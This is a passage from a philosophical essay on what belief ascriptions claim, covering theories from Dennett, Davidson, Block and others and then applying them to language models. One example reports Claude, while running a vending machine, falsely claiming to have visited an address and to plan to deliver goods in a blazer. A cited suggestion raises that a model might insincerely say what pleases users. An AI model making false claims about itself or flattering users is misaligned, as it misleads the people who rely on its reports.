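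Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is more to find out about the driver. They suggest that people store beliefs in separate fragments and draw on different fragments for different activities. Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he didn't normally use them together. The driver may likewise have stored the news about the bridge and failed to retrieve it while planning his route. Psychologists can test this by comparing what he recalls unaided with what he recognises when prompted. If a slight prompt is enough for him to remember the news, a failure to retrieve it is a better explanation than a failure to store it. But Bob still wouldn't know whether to say that the driver "believed" it at the time, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that their theory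 often fits everyday yes-or-no ascriptions badly.

Their main complaint is that dispositions don't explain enough. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking, and when it does break, the causes are the blow and the structure of the glass. If the structure behind Ann's dispositions consists of representations, they argue, then the representations are the beliefs. Schwitzgebel answers that we can correctly say the glass broke because it was fragile. He also asks us to imagine two friends, Trina and Jordan, who share every disposition typical of thinking that plaid dungarees are hideous, but whose minds have different architectures. If we said that Trina "believes" it and Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what they have in common, because that is what matters when we buy either of them a present. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word.

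This is a strong argument about everyday usage, but it doesn't show that psychologists should use the word in the same way, since they may care about the difference between Trina and Jordan. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel conceded that he would abandon dispositionalism on the day scientists could point to the exact structure a person has if they believe that their daughter is at school. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to extraversion, where he thinks finding the underlying structure would change nothing.

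### Charity

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs if and only if attributing those beliefs to it explains or predicts its behaviour well enough. Donald Davidson came to this view by reworking Quine's story of the linguist. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he required that the evidence for an interpretation be available to someone who does not yet understand the speaker, so it can't include detailed information about what the speaker believes. The interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and meanings together.

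Suppose she can tell which sentences Karl holds true. As with the fox, what he accepts depends on both his meanings and his beliefs, so it seems that she must know one before she can discover the other. Davidson's solution, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, was to hold one factor steady while studying the other. She does this by following the principle of charity, which means assuming that Karl is mostly right about what is going on around him and that his beliefs are mostly consistent. She notices that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby and seldom otherwise, and concludes that it means that it is raining. One dry day, a sprinkler wets the window and Karl says "Es regnet". She could change her translation to "It is raining or a sprinkler is on", but if he has watched sprinklers before without saying it, the better explanation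 is that he now has a false belief.

A principle of charity could make people look wiser than they are, for example by crediting someone who has read only newspapers full of lies with true beliefs about politics. The version in *Radical Interpretation*, by Lewis (1974), avoids this. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires we would have in his place, including errors if his evidence is misleading. Under another principle, we choose beliefs and desires that make his behaviour rational.

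The principle of charity resembles the assumptions Bob makes about Ann's desires, but Bob can check whether Ann likes getting wet. Davidson regarded charity as part of what interpretation is, so on his view no observation could show that Karl was wrong about nearly everything around him. An interpreter who reached that conclusion would only have shown that she had failed to understand him. She can still discover that particular ascriptions are false, but she can't test the principle itself in the same way.

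Lewis belongs only partly in this group, since he also required mental states to be inner states with the right causes and effects. He held that interpretation determines what those states are about. In a postscript, Lewis (1983) called his original statement of the problem unduly individualistic, because Karl is not the only one of his kind.

### Real patterns and rival interpretations

Daniel Dennett's version starts from prediction. We can predict a diver's path through the air from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from what the heart is for. But to predict that Heddy will board up her windows, make phone calls and buy supplies, we do much better to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. On his view, Heddy's having the belief consists in her behaviour following a pattern that the ascription captures.

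*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains when a pattern is really there, using a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, each alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, and stating the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so the list of exceptions takes only 90 bits. With more errors, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. "Ann expects rain" is a short description of her taking in the washing, shutting the skylight, cancelling a picnic and ordering a taxi, with the forgotten umbrella as an exception.

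This makes the ascription a factual claim that can fail when its predictions are tested. Dennett gives the example of someone who defends an interpretation by insisting that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, a fantasy she had because of something else. If every failed prediction has to be explained with another story like this, the interpretation no longer gives a shorter description of her behaviour.

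But two descriptions may be about equally short and allow for different exceptions. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her behavior well, and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's that she won't. Even if she does kill herself, Dennett argues, Jones may be entitled to count this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. There may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

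Davidson thought such differences were harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But in Dennett's example, Brown and Jones would bet on different outcomes. Dennett concludes that the choice between their patterns is up to the observer, which the factual-hypothesis thesis rules out. One could limit the problem by counting an ascription as true if every good enough interpretation includes it, false if none does, and neither if they disagree. Most ordinary ascriptions, including the one about Ann, would probably still be true or false.

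Fodor would say that Brown and Jones are both looking at the blurred output of an orderly process in Ella's brain, and that if we could examine that process we would know who was right. Dennett replies that order in behaviour can also arise from many small processes, none of which has that order. He accepts that his claim of indeterminacy depends on Fodor being wrong about this. So whether there is a fact about Ella's beliefs that both interpreters have missed is partly a scientific question.

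### Aunt Bertha's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that separates these accounts. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly, basing the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha might have said to keep them convincing. When someone types sentence A, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

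Nobody could build Block's machine. He roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

Block was writing about intelligence, but we can also ask whether his machine has beliefs. Suppose the programmers imagined that Aunt Bertha expected rain. The machine prints that it will rain, that its visitor should take in the washing and, when told that the sky is clear, that it is surprised. Does it believe that it will rain?

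A representationalist can say no, because each answer comes from a separate entry rather than from a single shared state, and a programmer could change the advice about the washing without affecting anything else. Lewis could probably say the same, given his requirement about inner states. A dispositionalist who counts only verbal behaviour has to say yes. It seems that an interpretationist such as Davidson or Dennett does too, because the ascription predicts the machine's replies very well. Schwitzgebel remarks that on their accounts even something made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved like a believer. His own account includes dispositions to have experiences, so if the machine has no experiences, he can count it as at most an in-between case.

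These philosophers agree about everything the machine would print and about how it works, so no further experiment on it would settle their dispute. They disagree about whether its workings matter to whether it has the belief. A representationalist concludes from them that the ascription was false, while an interpretationist concludes that the machine has the belief in an unusual way.

One reply is to require that a believer produce its behaviour without searching an astronomically long list. Block considered a similar amendment for intelligence and pointed out that it gives up the original position, because it sets a condition on internal processing. He also denied that such conditions are unfair to minds unlike ours, since one can deny that a list-searching machine is intelligent and still accept that Martians are, even if their minds work quite differently from human ones. An interpretationist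 may do better to accept that the machine would have beliefs and add that it is too large to exist. The example would then show what the two accounts disagree about, but not that they disagree about any actual person.

### A theory that may be false

Eliminativists such as Churchland agree with Fodor about what the everyday theory of belief claims, but expect neuroscience to refute it. If neuroscientists could fully explain Ann's behaviour without mentioning any state resembling the belief that it will rain, eliminativists would conclude that she had no such belief. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Churchland compares what a person says to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid in the brain. On this picture, the sentence "it will rain" loses much of the structure of Ann's inner state.

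Churchland's critics point out that the theory works well. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck because he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing signals through his nerves. Churchland agreed that no other theory has matched this record. But theories can succeed without being true, as astronomers once predicted the movements of the planets using celestial spheres that do not exist. Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation* (2025), likewise argues that successful ascriptions don't establish that there are states with propositional content. He thinks they do show that the mind's architecture has a logical or syntactic structure.

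The weak point in this reply is that much of our success in predicting behavior seems to depend on the content of the beliefs we ascribe. We can predict that Heddy will board up her windows and Ann will take an umbrella because Heddy expects a hurricane and Ann expects rain. An eliminativist has to explain why such predictions work so well if nobody expects anything. Dennett accepts Churchland's picture of the brain but not his conclusion. He compares ascriptions to indirect measurements of how a complicated brain disposes someone to behave, and considers beliefs real enough if we can predict well from those measurements.

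### Expressing a belief and taking on a commitment

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether "I believe" describes anything. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he observed that people use "I believe it's going to rain" in much the same way as "It's going to rain". Before saying that she believes it's going to rain, Ann looks at the sky rather than examining her own mind. Wittgenstein was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. It would be absurd for Ann to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. Yet she could sensibly say "It was raining, but I didn't believe it". If "I don't believe it" merely reported Ann's state of mind, the present-tense version should be no odder than the past-tense one. The absurdity makes sense if "I believe" normally commits Ann to a view about the weather, because "I don't believe it" then takes back her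 claim that it's raining.

This doesn't apply to Bob. He has to look at Ann to tell that she believes it will rain, and he can add without absurdity that it won't. Ann's and Bob's uses of "believe" are also connected. If Ann says "I believe it will rain" and Pia, who has just watched her hang out the washing, says "No, you don't", they contradict each other. That would be strange if only Pia were talking about Ann's beliefs. One can accept Wittgenstein's observation and still hold that Ann's sentence is true if and only if she has the belief. By saying it, she gives an opinion about the weather and also gives Bob evidence about her mind.

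Normative accounts also apply to Bob's sentence. In the most direct version, to ascribe a belief is to treat someone as having taken on a commitment. If Ann believes it will rain, others may ask her for reasons, expect her to accept what follows, and criticise her for planning a picnic. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, compares being a believer to social roles such as motherhood, which communities maintain through their attitudes about what people ought to do. Ascribing a belief can then help produce the predicted behaviour, because people try to meet others' expectations.

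If ascribing a belief means attributing a commitment, that affects what counts as evidence for it. Suppose Bob says Ann believes it will rain, and she then hangs out her washing under dark clouds. Bob can conclude that she doesn't expect rain, or he can keep the ascription and call her careless. If he could always do the second, nothing she did could refute him. He would also have to distinguish her belief from other commitments, because a press officer who announces that a project will finish on time has to answer for that statement whether or not she believes it.

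Zawidzki can reply that roles make people more predictable, so a person who consistently failed to act like a believer would not have the role. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, also defends the reality of socially constructed beliefs. Money depends on people's attitudes too, yet people can be wrong about how much is in their account. But the comparison works only if the role has enough content. Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, thinks it has very little, and borrows an example from Crispin Wright. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in because they like cold water or want to show how tough they are. Apart from saying that the sea is cold, or nodding when others say it, there may be hardly anything we expect everyone with that belief to do.

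### True without being real

Posłajko himself holds that beliefs exist and that statements about them can be true, but that beliefs are not real in the sense that interests scientists. He contrasts predators with valves. Predators seem to have a good deal in common besides hunting other animals, so biologists can learn surprising things about them as a group, whereas valves have nothing important in common except being valves. He thinks people who believe it will rain are like valves, in that we can group them together correctly and usefully, but their behaviour has no common inner cause to discover.

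He thinks this is the best conclusion from current evidence. He says he would change his mind if realists found a kind of state that has propositional content, causes behaviour, and obeys generalisations that go beyond our definition of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think social psychologists have already found such generalisations. In a 1959 experiment, people spent time turning knobs, a task designed to be boring, and the experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others it was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the people paid $1 believed they had lied for no good reason, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and that they removed the conflict by coming to believe the task had been fun.

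This is the right sort of evidence, because few people would predict the result from everyday ideas about belief, and the explanation depends on what the beliefs are about. But it isn't decisive, because the experimenters measured how much people said they liked a task. Posłajko could accept that some inner state changed and still doubt that it corresponds to any belief we would ordinarily ascribe.

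Posłajko also thinks that ordinary people are partly mistaken about beliefs. He says they ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour but then treat them as stored inner causes, as when they say that Ann took her umbrella because she believed it would rain. Schwitzgebel disagrees, since "because" does not always introduce an inner cause, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. He suspects that everyday thinking tends both to tie beliefs to behaviour and to treat them as inner causes. If so, dispositionalism is one acceptable way of making that thinking precise, and his disagreement with Posłajko is small. In *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Komorowska-Mach doubts that ordinary speakers are realists and suggests that the grammar of our language only makes them sound that way. Posłajko replies that the causal reading of "because" is simpler, since it gives the word the same meaning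 in psychology as elsewhere, but he admits that the evidence is not conclusive.

If he is right, we should stop using ascriptions to say what caused an action. Bob would still say that Ann believed it would rain, but he would say it to show what justified her in taking the umbrella. The evidence would then bear less on how Ann's mind works and more on whether her action made sense.

Fictionalists go further and treat talk about beliefs as a useful fiction. On this view, Bob speaks as if Ann had the sentence "It will rain" written inside her, much as we might speak of a computer's "desktop". What he says is literally untrue, but it is useful only if it fits how Ann behaves. A dispositionalist will say that Bob was claiming only this fit, so his sentence is true. To answer, the fictionalist must show that Bob's sentence literally means something stronger, and whether it does depends on the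 same disputed facts about what ordinary speakers have in mind.

### Which positions keep the thesis?

The table sorts the positions by how much of the factual-hypothesis thesis they preserve.

| Position | What would make Bob's sentence true | Does the thesis survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Ann has a representation that it will rain, and uses it as a belief | Yes |
| Eliminativism | The same, but nobody has such states | Yes, and every ascription is false |
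| Dispositionalism | Ann is disposed to act, feel and reason in the typical ways | Yes, with a different fact and no clear answer in in-between cases |
| Interpretationism | Crediting Ann with the belief explains or predicts her behaviour well enough | Yes, with a different fact, except where equally good interpretations disagree |
| Normative accounts | Ann has the commitments or social role of someone who believes it | In part, since the fact also concerns what others expect of her |
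| Posłajko's non-realism | Ann meets our everyday criteria, without any inner cause that believers share | Yes, in the thin sense of "fact" |
| Fictionalism | Nothing that Ann is actually like, though the fiction may fit her behaviour | No, if we take the sentence literally |

Wittgenstein's remark about "I believe" is not in the table because it concerns what Ann does with her own sentence. It would count against the thesis only if Bob also used his sentence to express a view about the weather.

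## What is claimed when someone says that a language model believes something?

Engineers ascribed beliefs to machines long before language models existed. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) defended the practice using the example of a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about anything else, including the weather and whether the heating is on.

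McCarthy called an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that we don't need beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he thought the ascription was legitimate, which is doubtful by his own definition. If Bob hears that Ann believes the room is too cold, he can expect her to put on a jumper, complain, or look for an open window. If he hears the same about the thermostat, he can expect only that it will send a signal to the furnace.

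McCarthy's other examples are more persuasive. When a computer shared by many users won't run someone's program, the person fixing it may wonder whether the system believes that the program has just run, or that the user's quota is used up. McCarthy noted that people can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about how the system works. When it was too hot upstairs in his own home, he hypothesized that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. A plumber found a stuck valve, so both hypotheses were false.

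McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs, rather than defining each belief separately. The set should be fairly consistent, include the obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly as information comes in, and explain the machine's behaviour given its goals. It should also be no larger than necessary, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. A machine believes something if every reasonably good set includes it. McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. Quine would have wanted more than this, but for practical purposes it is sensible to expect the same of belief ascriptions.

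### Three readings of "80% confident"

Suppose a researcher writes that a model is 80% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. She may mean this literally, as a claim about the model's state of mind. She may be using "confident" as shorthand for a number she can get from the model. Or she may be talking about a character the model is playing, as one might say that Hamlet is fairly sure his uncle is guilty.

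| Reading | What the sentence says | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The model has a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film | It has a different credence, or none |
| Shorthand for a token probability | After "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", "True" has a probability of 0.8 | The probability is different |
| Shorthand for an elicited number | A certain procedure for getting a confidence figure from the model gives 80% | The procedure gives another figure |
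| Role | The character the model is playing is 80% sure | The character's words don't fit that degree of confidence |

All four versions in the table can be false. But the two kinds of shorthand are only about numbers, so someone who denies that machines have minds can accept them. For example, an almanac might print "80%" beside every kind of day on which it has rained four times out of five. Its figures would be very reliable, but nobody would conclude that the almanac expects rain.

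Keeling and Street first argue that because such sentences seem to describe a model's confidence, we should read them literally unless another reading is better. Researchers write that models are confident about who directed a film or whether an inference is valid. If these researchers meant only token probabilities, their claims would all concern which token follows a given text.

The elicited-number reading is harder to dismiss, because many of the techniques come from practical projects. To limit misinformation, developers might train a model to attach a percentage to each of its claims. The model is calibrated if 80% of the claims it marks "80%" are true, and likewise for other percentages. Users can then rely on the percentages whether or not the model has credences. Keeling and Street reply that the developers of these techniques usually say they want models to be honest about their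 internal states. Some of these developers also warn that a model could become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. This warning would be pointless if they cared only about the numbers.

This is good evidence of what those researchers hope to measure, but weaker evidence of what any particular sentence means. Someone may hope to measure a model's confidence one day and meanwhile use "confidence" as the heading for a column of figures. Keeling and Street accept that there are exceptions. If the writer would agree that the procedure might give 80% when the model is really much less sure, she is probably using the word literally.

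Taken literally, the claim is also quite strong. Researchers use "credence" for a state that helps explain what a model does, not for whatever Savage's theorem would assign, since they don't usually infer a model's credences from its choices between bets. They take this state to be the same kind of state that people have. Keeling and Street quote a comparison between two models with equal scores and two students who pick the same exam answer, one with less certainty than the other. The comparison works only if a computer can realise the same kind of mental state as a brain. Functionalists accept this because they think that whether a state is a credence depends on what it does, not on what it is made of.

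### Do models have such states?

In July 2024, Keeling and Street concluded that language models plausibly have credences, but that nobody had shown it. They set aside what models say about their own confidence. Human writers often say that they are 80% sure of something, and developers train models to reproduce human language. A model would therefore probably produce such sentences whether or not it had credences, so the sentences are weak evidence that it has any. Keeling and Street leave open that self-reports could be good evidence in some circumstances, for example if someone showed that the reports depend on the state they describe.

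They find an inference to the best explanation more promising. Philosophers use this kind of inference to argue that electrons exist, because the success of theories that mention electrons would be a miracle if there were none. The argument about models starts from abilities such as one shown in tests published in 2023, in which a model explored a simulated environment by giving commands such as "move left", received descriptions in text, and then described the layout. One explanation is that the model had internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about where things were. If this is the best explanation, we have a reason to believe that it had such states.

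Keeling and Street think this is too quick, because the model might have succeeded by using statistical patterns in language, without anything like a credence. Researchers had also used a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it was processing was true. This suggests that the activations contain information about truth, but a state can carry such information without being a belief. For example, if a model's desires happened to be stronger for true propositions, someone could use those desires to predict which propositions were true. And even a belief-like state may not come in degrees the way a credence does.

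More evidence has appeared since 2024, from both the internals of models and their behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test programs across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. One natural explanation is that the agent believes, for example, that a certain file contains the error, but whether this is the best explanation depends on the alternatives.

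### "It only predicts the next word"

Many sceptics think that a model's training to predict the next word explains what it writes better than belief does. They see no need to suppose that it believes anything about Fincher when it writes his name. Emily Bender and her colleagues gave this view its slogan in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots".

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that two explanations compete only if accepting one means rejecting the other. A neuroscientist could describe every nerve signal that led Ann to pick up her umbrella, and most people would still say that she took it because she expected rain. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a model has to explain why nerve signals don't rule them out in Ann.

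We also can't tell from the training objective how a model meets it. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model must find the conclusion of an argument. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's initial training in token prediction that it only predicts tokens. The inference leaves out post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but leaving descendants isn't all that people do.

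The sceptic might say that the explanation without beliefs is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity is a reason to choose one explanation over another only when they are otherwise equally good. "It was trained to predict text" fits anything a model might write, so we can't use it to predict what the model will write. Suppose a model correctly says where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out. If it can keep track of what people believe, it should also succeed with new stories about other people and objects. If it relies on superficial patterns, small changes to the story should make it fail. Both explanations are compatible with training on next-word prediction, and an experiment can help us choose between them.

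Failures need careful interpretation too. Models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters. The mistake is therefore more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make odd mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

Another version of the sceptical argument is that a model that has only ever received text can't have beliefs, because it has no connection with the things the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that there is an indirect connection, since cats cause people to write about cats and this writing affects the model. A thing also need not cause its representation. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Many current models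 also process images, so the objection doesn't apply to them in the same way.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the suggestion that models merely repeat what they have memorised. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model did just as well in those games as in the others. A device like Block's Aunt Bertha machine, with a list of only the training games, would have had no entry for them. This is strong evidence against memorisation in that case, though a model can go beyond its training data without having beliefs.

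The argument from training succeeds against some inferences. If a model says that it feels sad, the many descriptions of sadness in its training data explain the sentence quite well, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the claim that the model feels anything. Keeling and Street set aside what models say about their confidence for the same reason. The argument is harder to apply when a model finds and repairs an error in an unfamiliar program, because the model has to correct the program, not just sound as if it knows what is wrong.

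Some philosophers go further than answering the sceptics. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025, without first choosing a theory of belief, that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. But Aunt Bertha's machine also seems to answer questions, so anyone who denies that it has beliefs will want to know what a model does differently. One can say that the machine doesn't really answer questions, but then we need to look at how a model produces its replies before saying that the model really answers them.

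Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious view called modest inflationism. When something behaves as if it has a mind, they think we should assume it has one unless we find evidence against it. They limit this to mental states that require little of whatever has them, such as beliefs, and are more cautious about consciousness. If a model meets the representationalist's conditions for belief, it has what they call an F-belief, after Fodor. They regard this as a real mental state even if human belief involves more.

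This makes it easier for an ascription to be true, but it also changes its meaning. The researchers whom Keeling and Street describe claimed that models have the same kind of state as people. If human belief involves more than F-belief, showing that a model has an F-belief won't show that those researchers were right.

### Characters and the actor behind them

The sceptical view of Murray Shanahan and his colleagues (2023) is closer to the role reading. They recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. We can then use words such as "believes" to predict what it will say, as we do with a character in a play, without supposing that it is like a person. They did not claim to have shown that nothing mental lies behind the part.

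Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes a good example of this. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine in its offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. It makes more sense to say that the model had started playing the role of a human shopkeeper than that it had a settled belief about its clothes.

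Shevlin compares three frameworks. If models are "mindless machines", saying that they believe things is both false and inappropriate. If they are "mere roleplayers", saying so is still false but can help us understand and predict what they do. In McCarthy's terms, such ascriptions are useful without being legitimate. If models are "minimal cognitive agents", some ascriptions are literally true, although a model may have few mental states besides beliefs, desires and intentions.

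Shevlin's main objection to the roleplay framework is that a role normally needs an actor. We can predict what Hamlet will say because the playwright and the actor have minds and know how such a person would behave. If there is no mind behind a chatbot's character, something else has to explain why our predictions succeed. A sceptic could point to the millions of people who wrote the training data, and add that a film character doesn't need a mind in the projector. But unlike a film, a chatbot can answer a new question, read a document that nobody has seen before, search for more information and change its plan. Shevlin thinks this is hard to explain without attributing at least some beliefs and goals to whatever is playing the part. This is a good reason to look for such beliefs and goals, but it doesn't show that the actor's beliefs are the ones the character expresses.

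Shevlin's own suggestion depends on a distinction between deep and shallow mental concepts. Some people report having no mental images, yet they can still work out what a shape would look like if it were rotated. We say that they solve the problem without a mental image, rather than with an unusual kind of image, because having a mental image requires a certain kind of process as well as the right answer. Shevlin calls such concepts deep. He thinks belief is comparatively shallow, since we usually ascribe it because of what someone does over a long period, and we care less about the mechanism.

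Fodor and many other representationalists would disagree. Shevlin replies that the answer partly depends on what we want to explain. A biologist who studies sight in vertebrates will count a certain type of light-sensitive cell as essential. One who studies sight in all animals won't, because insects use a different type. Similarly, even if models lack some features of human belief, people and models may share a broader kind of state. Shevlin adds that this state may vary by degree in several ways, such as how it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other information. A chess computer has something belief-like about the position on the board but can use it only to play chess, and McCarthy's thermostat is limited in the same way. A language model can use what it has read about Fincher in a far wider range of tasks.

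On this view, a model may be an in-between case, like Schwitzgebel's driver. Researchers can still investigate where it falls on each dimension, but how many dimensions a state must score well on to count as a belief depends partly on how we choose to use the word.

### What has the belief?

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs. Almost every theory of belief requires beliefs to guide action, but a model's behaviour can change a great deal when someone slightly rewords the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent. A conversation about poetry and another about chess would then be no more inconsistent than two people with different interests.

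To assess this reply, we have to say what "the model" refers to. It may be the weights, which are the same in every conversation. It may be an instance, which is the weights together with a particular text in the context window (the text the model can currently process). Or it may be a persona, a stable character with its own apparent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers aim for in post-training.

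Suppose two people are using the same model. One has pasted in the coordinates of some American cities, asks whether Los Angeles is east of Reno, and gets the answer yes. The other, who is planning a drive from Reno to the Pacific coast, asks the same question and gets the answer no. Assume that each answer expresses what the believer believes at the time.

- If the weights are the believer, there is only one believer, and it has given both answers. It cannot have a settled belief that Los Angeles is east of Reno, because it would then have said yes to both users. The second answer refutes the ascription.
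- If each instance is a believer, there are two. The first may believe that Los Angeles is east of Reno and the second that it isn't, just as Ann and Pia can give opposite forecasts. Neither answer refutes the ascription to the other instance.

As with Ann's umbrella, the refutation depends on an auxiliary assumption, here that the answers are sincere. If we gave that up, we could still say that the weights believe Los Angeles is east of Reno. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. But we would then need independent evidence that the second answer was insincere.

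Treating each instance as a separate believer also makes attributions of belief harder to test, because a disagreement between conversations then shows only that two believers disagree. Comparing conversations can never refute the claim that either instance holds a particular belief, so the researcher has to ask further questions within a conversation. If the second instance believes that Los Angeles is west of Reno, it should also answer that someone driving due north from Los Angeles would have Reno on their right. The answer "on the left" would be evidence against attributing that belief to it.

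The reply also doesn't cover every contradiction. If the two users had sent the same text, the weights and the context would have been identical until the model began its answer. The random choice of tokens could still have led to different answers, and we could not explain them by saying that the two instances had different beliefs beforehand.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a longer list of candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers. In 2025, Chalmers rejected the model itself because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers also considered the model as it runs in one conversation, on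 whatever hardware, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. But a company can switch models partway through a conversation, so he preferred the whole conversation thread, including any change of model.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models partway through a conversation produces a new mind. A model processing a conversation stores some intermediate results and uses them to compute later tokens. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before Claude began the line, which ended "like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the stored results. It would have to compute its own from the text, and might end the line with "habit" instead. On their view, it is misleading to say that a single believer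 persisted through the switch and changed its plan.

Their argument is also a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, and that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. The stored results contain much more than the transcript. But when a company moves a conversation to a different server, it usually recomputes these results from the transcript. The same model then produces almost the same results, so one can say either that the instance continues or that a near-perfect copy replaces it. This distinction seldom matters for testing a belief, since the original and the copy should give the same answers.

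Personas add a further complication because they can change within a conversation. In some long exchanges, a model stops acting as an assistant and describes itself as a conscious being. Beckmann and Butlin took one such conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B and altered the stored results for the model's own earlier replies, moving them towards its usual assistant persona while leaving the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that stored results help maintain a persona.

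Suppose the model denies being conscious early in such a conversation and later insists that it is. If the believer is the instance, it has changed its mind. If each persona within the conversation is a separate believer, one has replaced another and neither has changed its mind. Beckmann and Butlin also consider a view on which a persona is the same believer wherever it appears. A denial by the same persona in a different conversation would then be evidence against saying that it believes it is conscious, just as it would be if the believer were the weights.

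They don't choose between these views. One argument for treating personas as separate is that each has more coherent apparent beliefs and values than the conversation as a whole. One argument against is that a new persona has access to everything stored under the old one. Another is that people usually say Phineas Gage, a railway worker, survived as the same person even though his character changed after an iron rod went through his brain.

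The philosopher Grace Helton's account of belief gives another reason to hesitate before ascribing beliefs to the weights. She argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. Evidence in a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, if Helton is right, the weights store representations that are not beliefs, but a model could still have beliefs in its activations.

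The best subject for a belief attribution may also depend on the belief. If a model gives the same answer about the capital of France in every conversation, it is reasonable to explain this by its weights, whether or not we call what they store a belief. If a user has just told the model that his name is Bob, only the instance in that conversation could believe it, so asking the same model in another conversation would not test whether it does.

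## Can a model's beliefs be tested from what it says and does?

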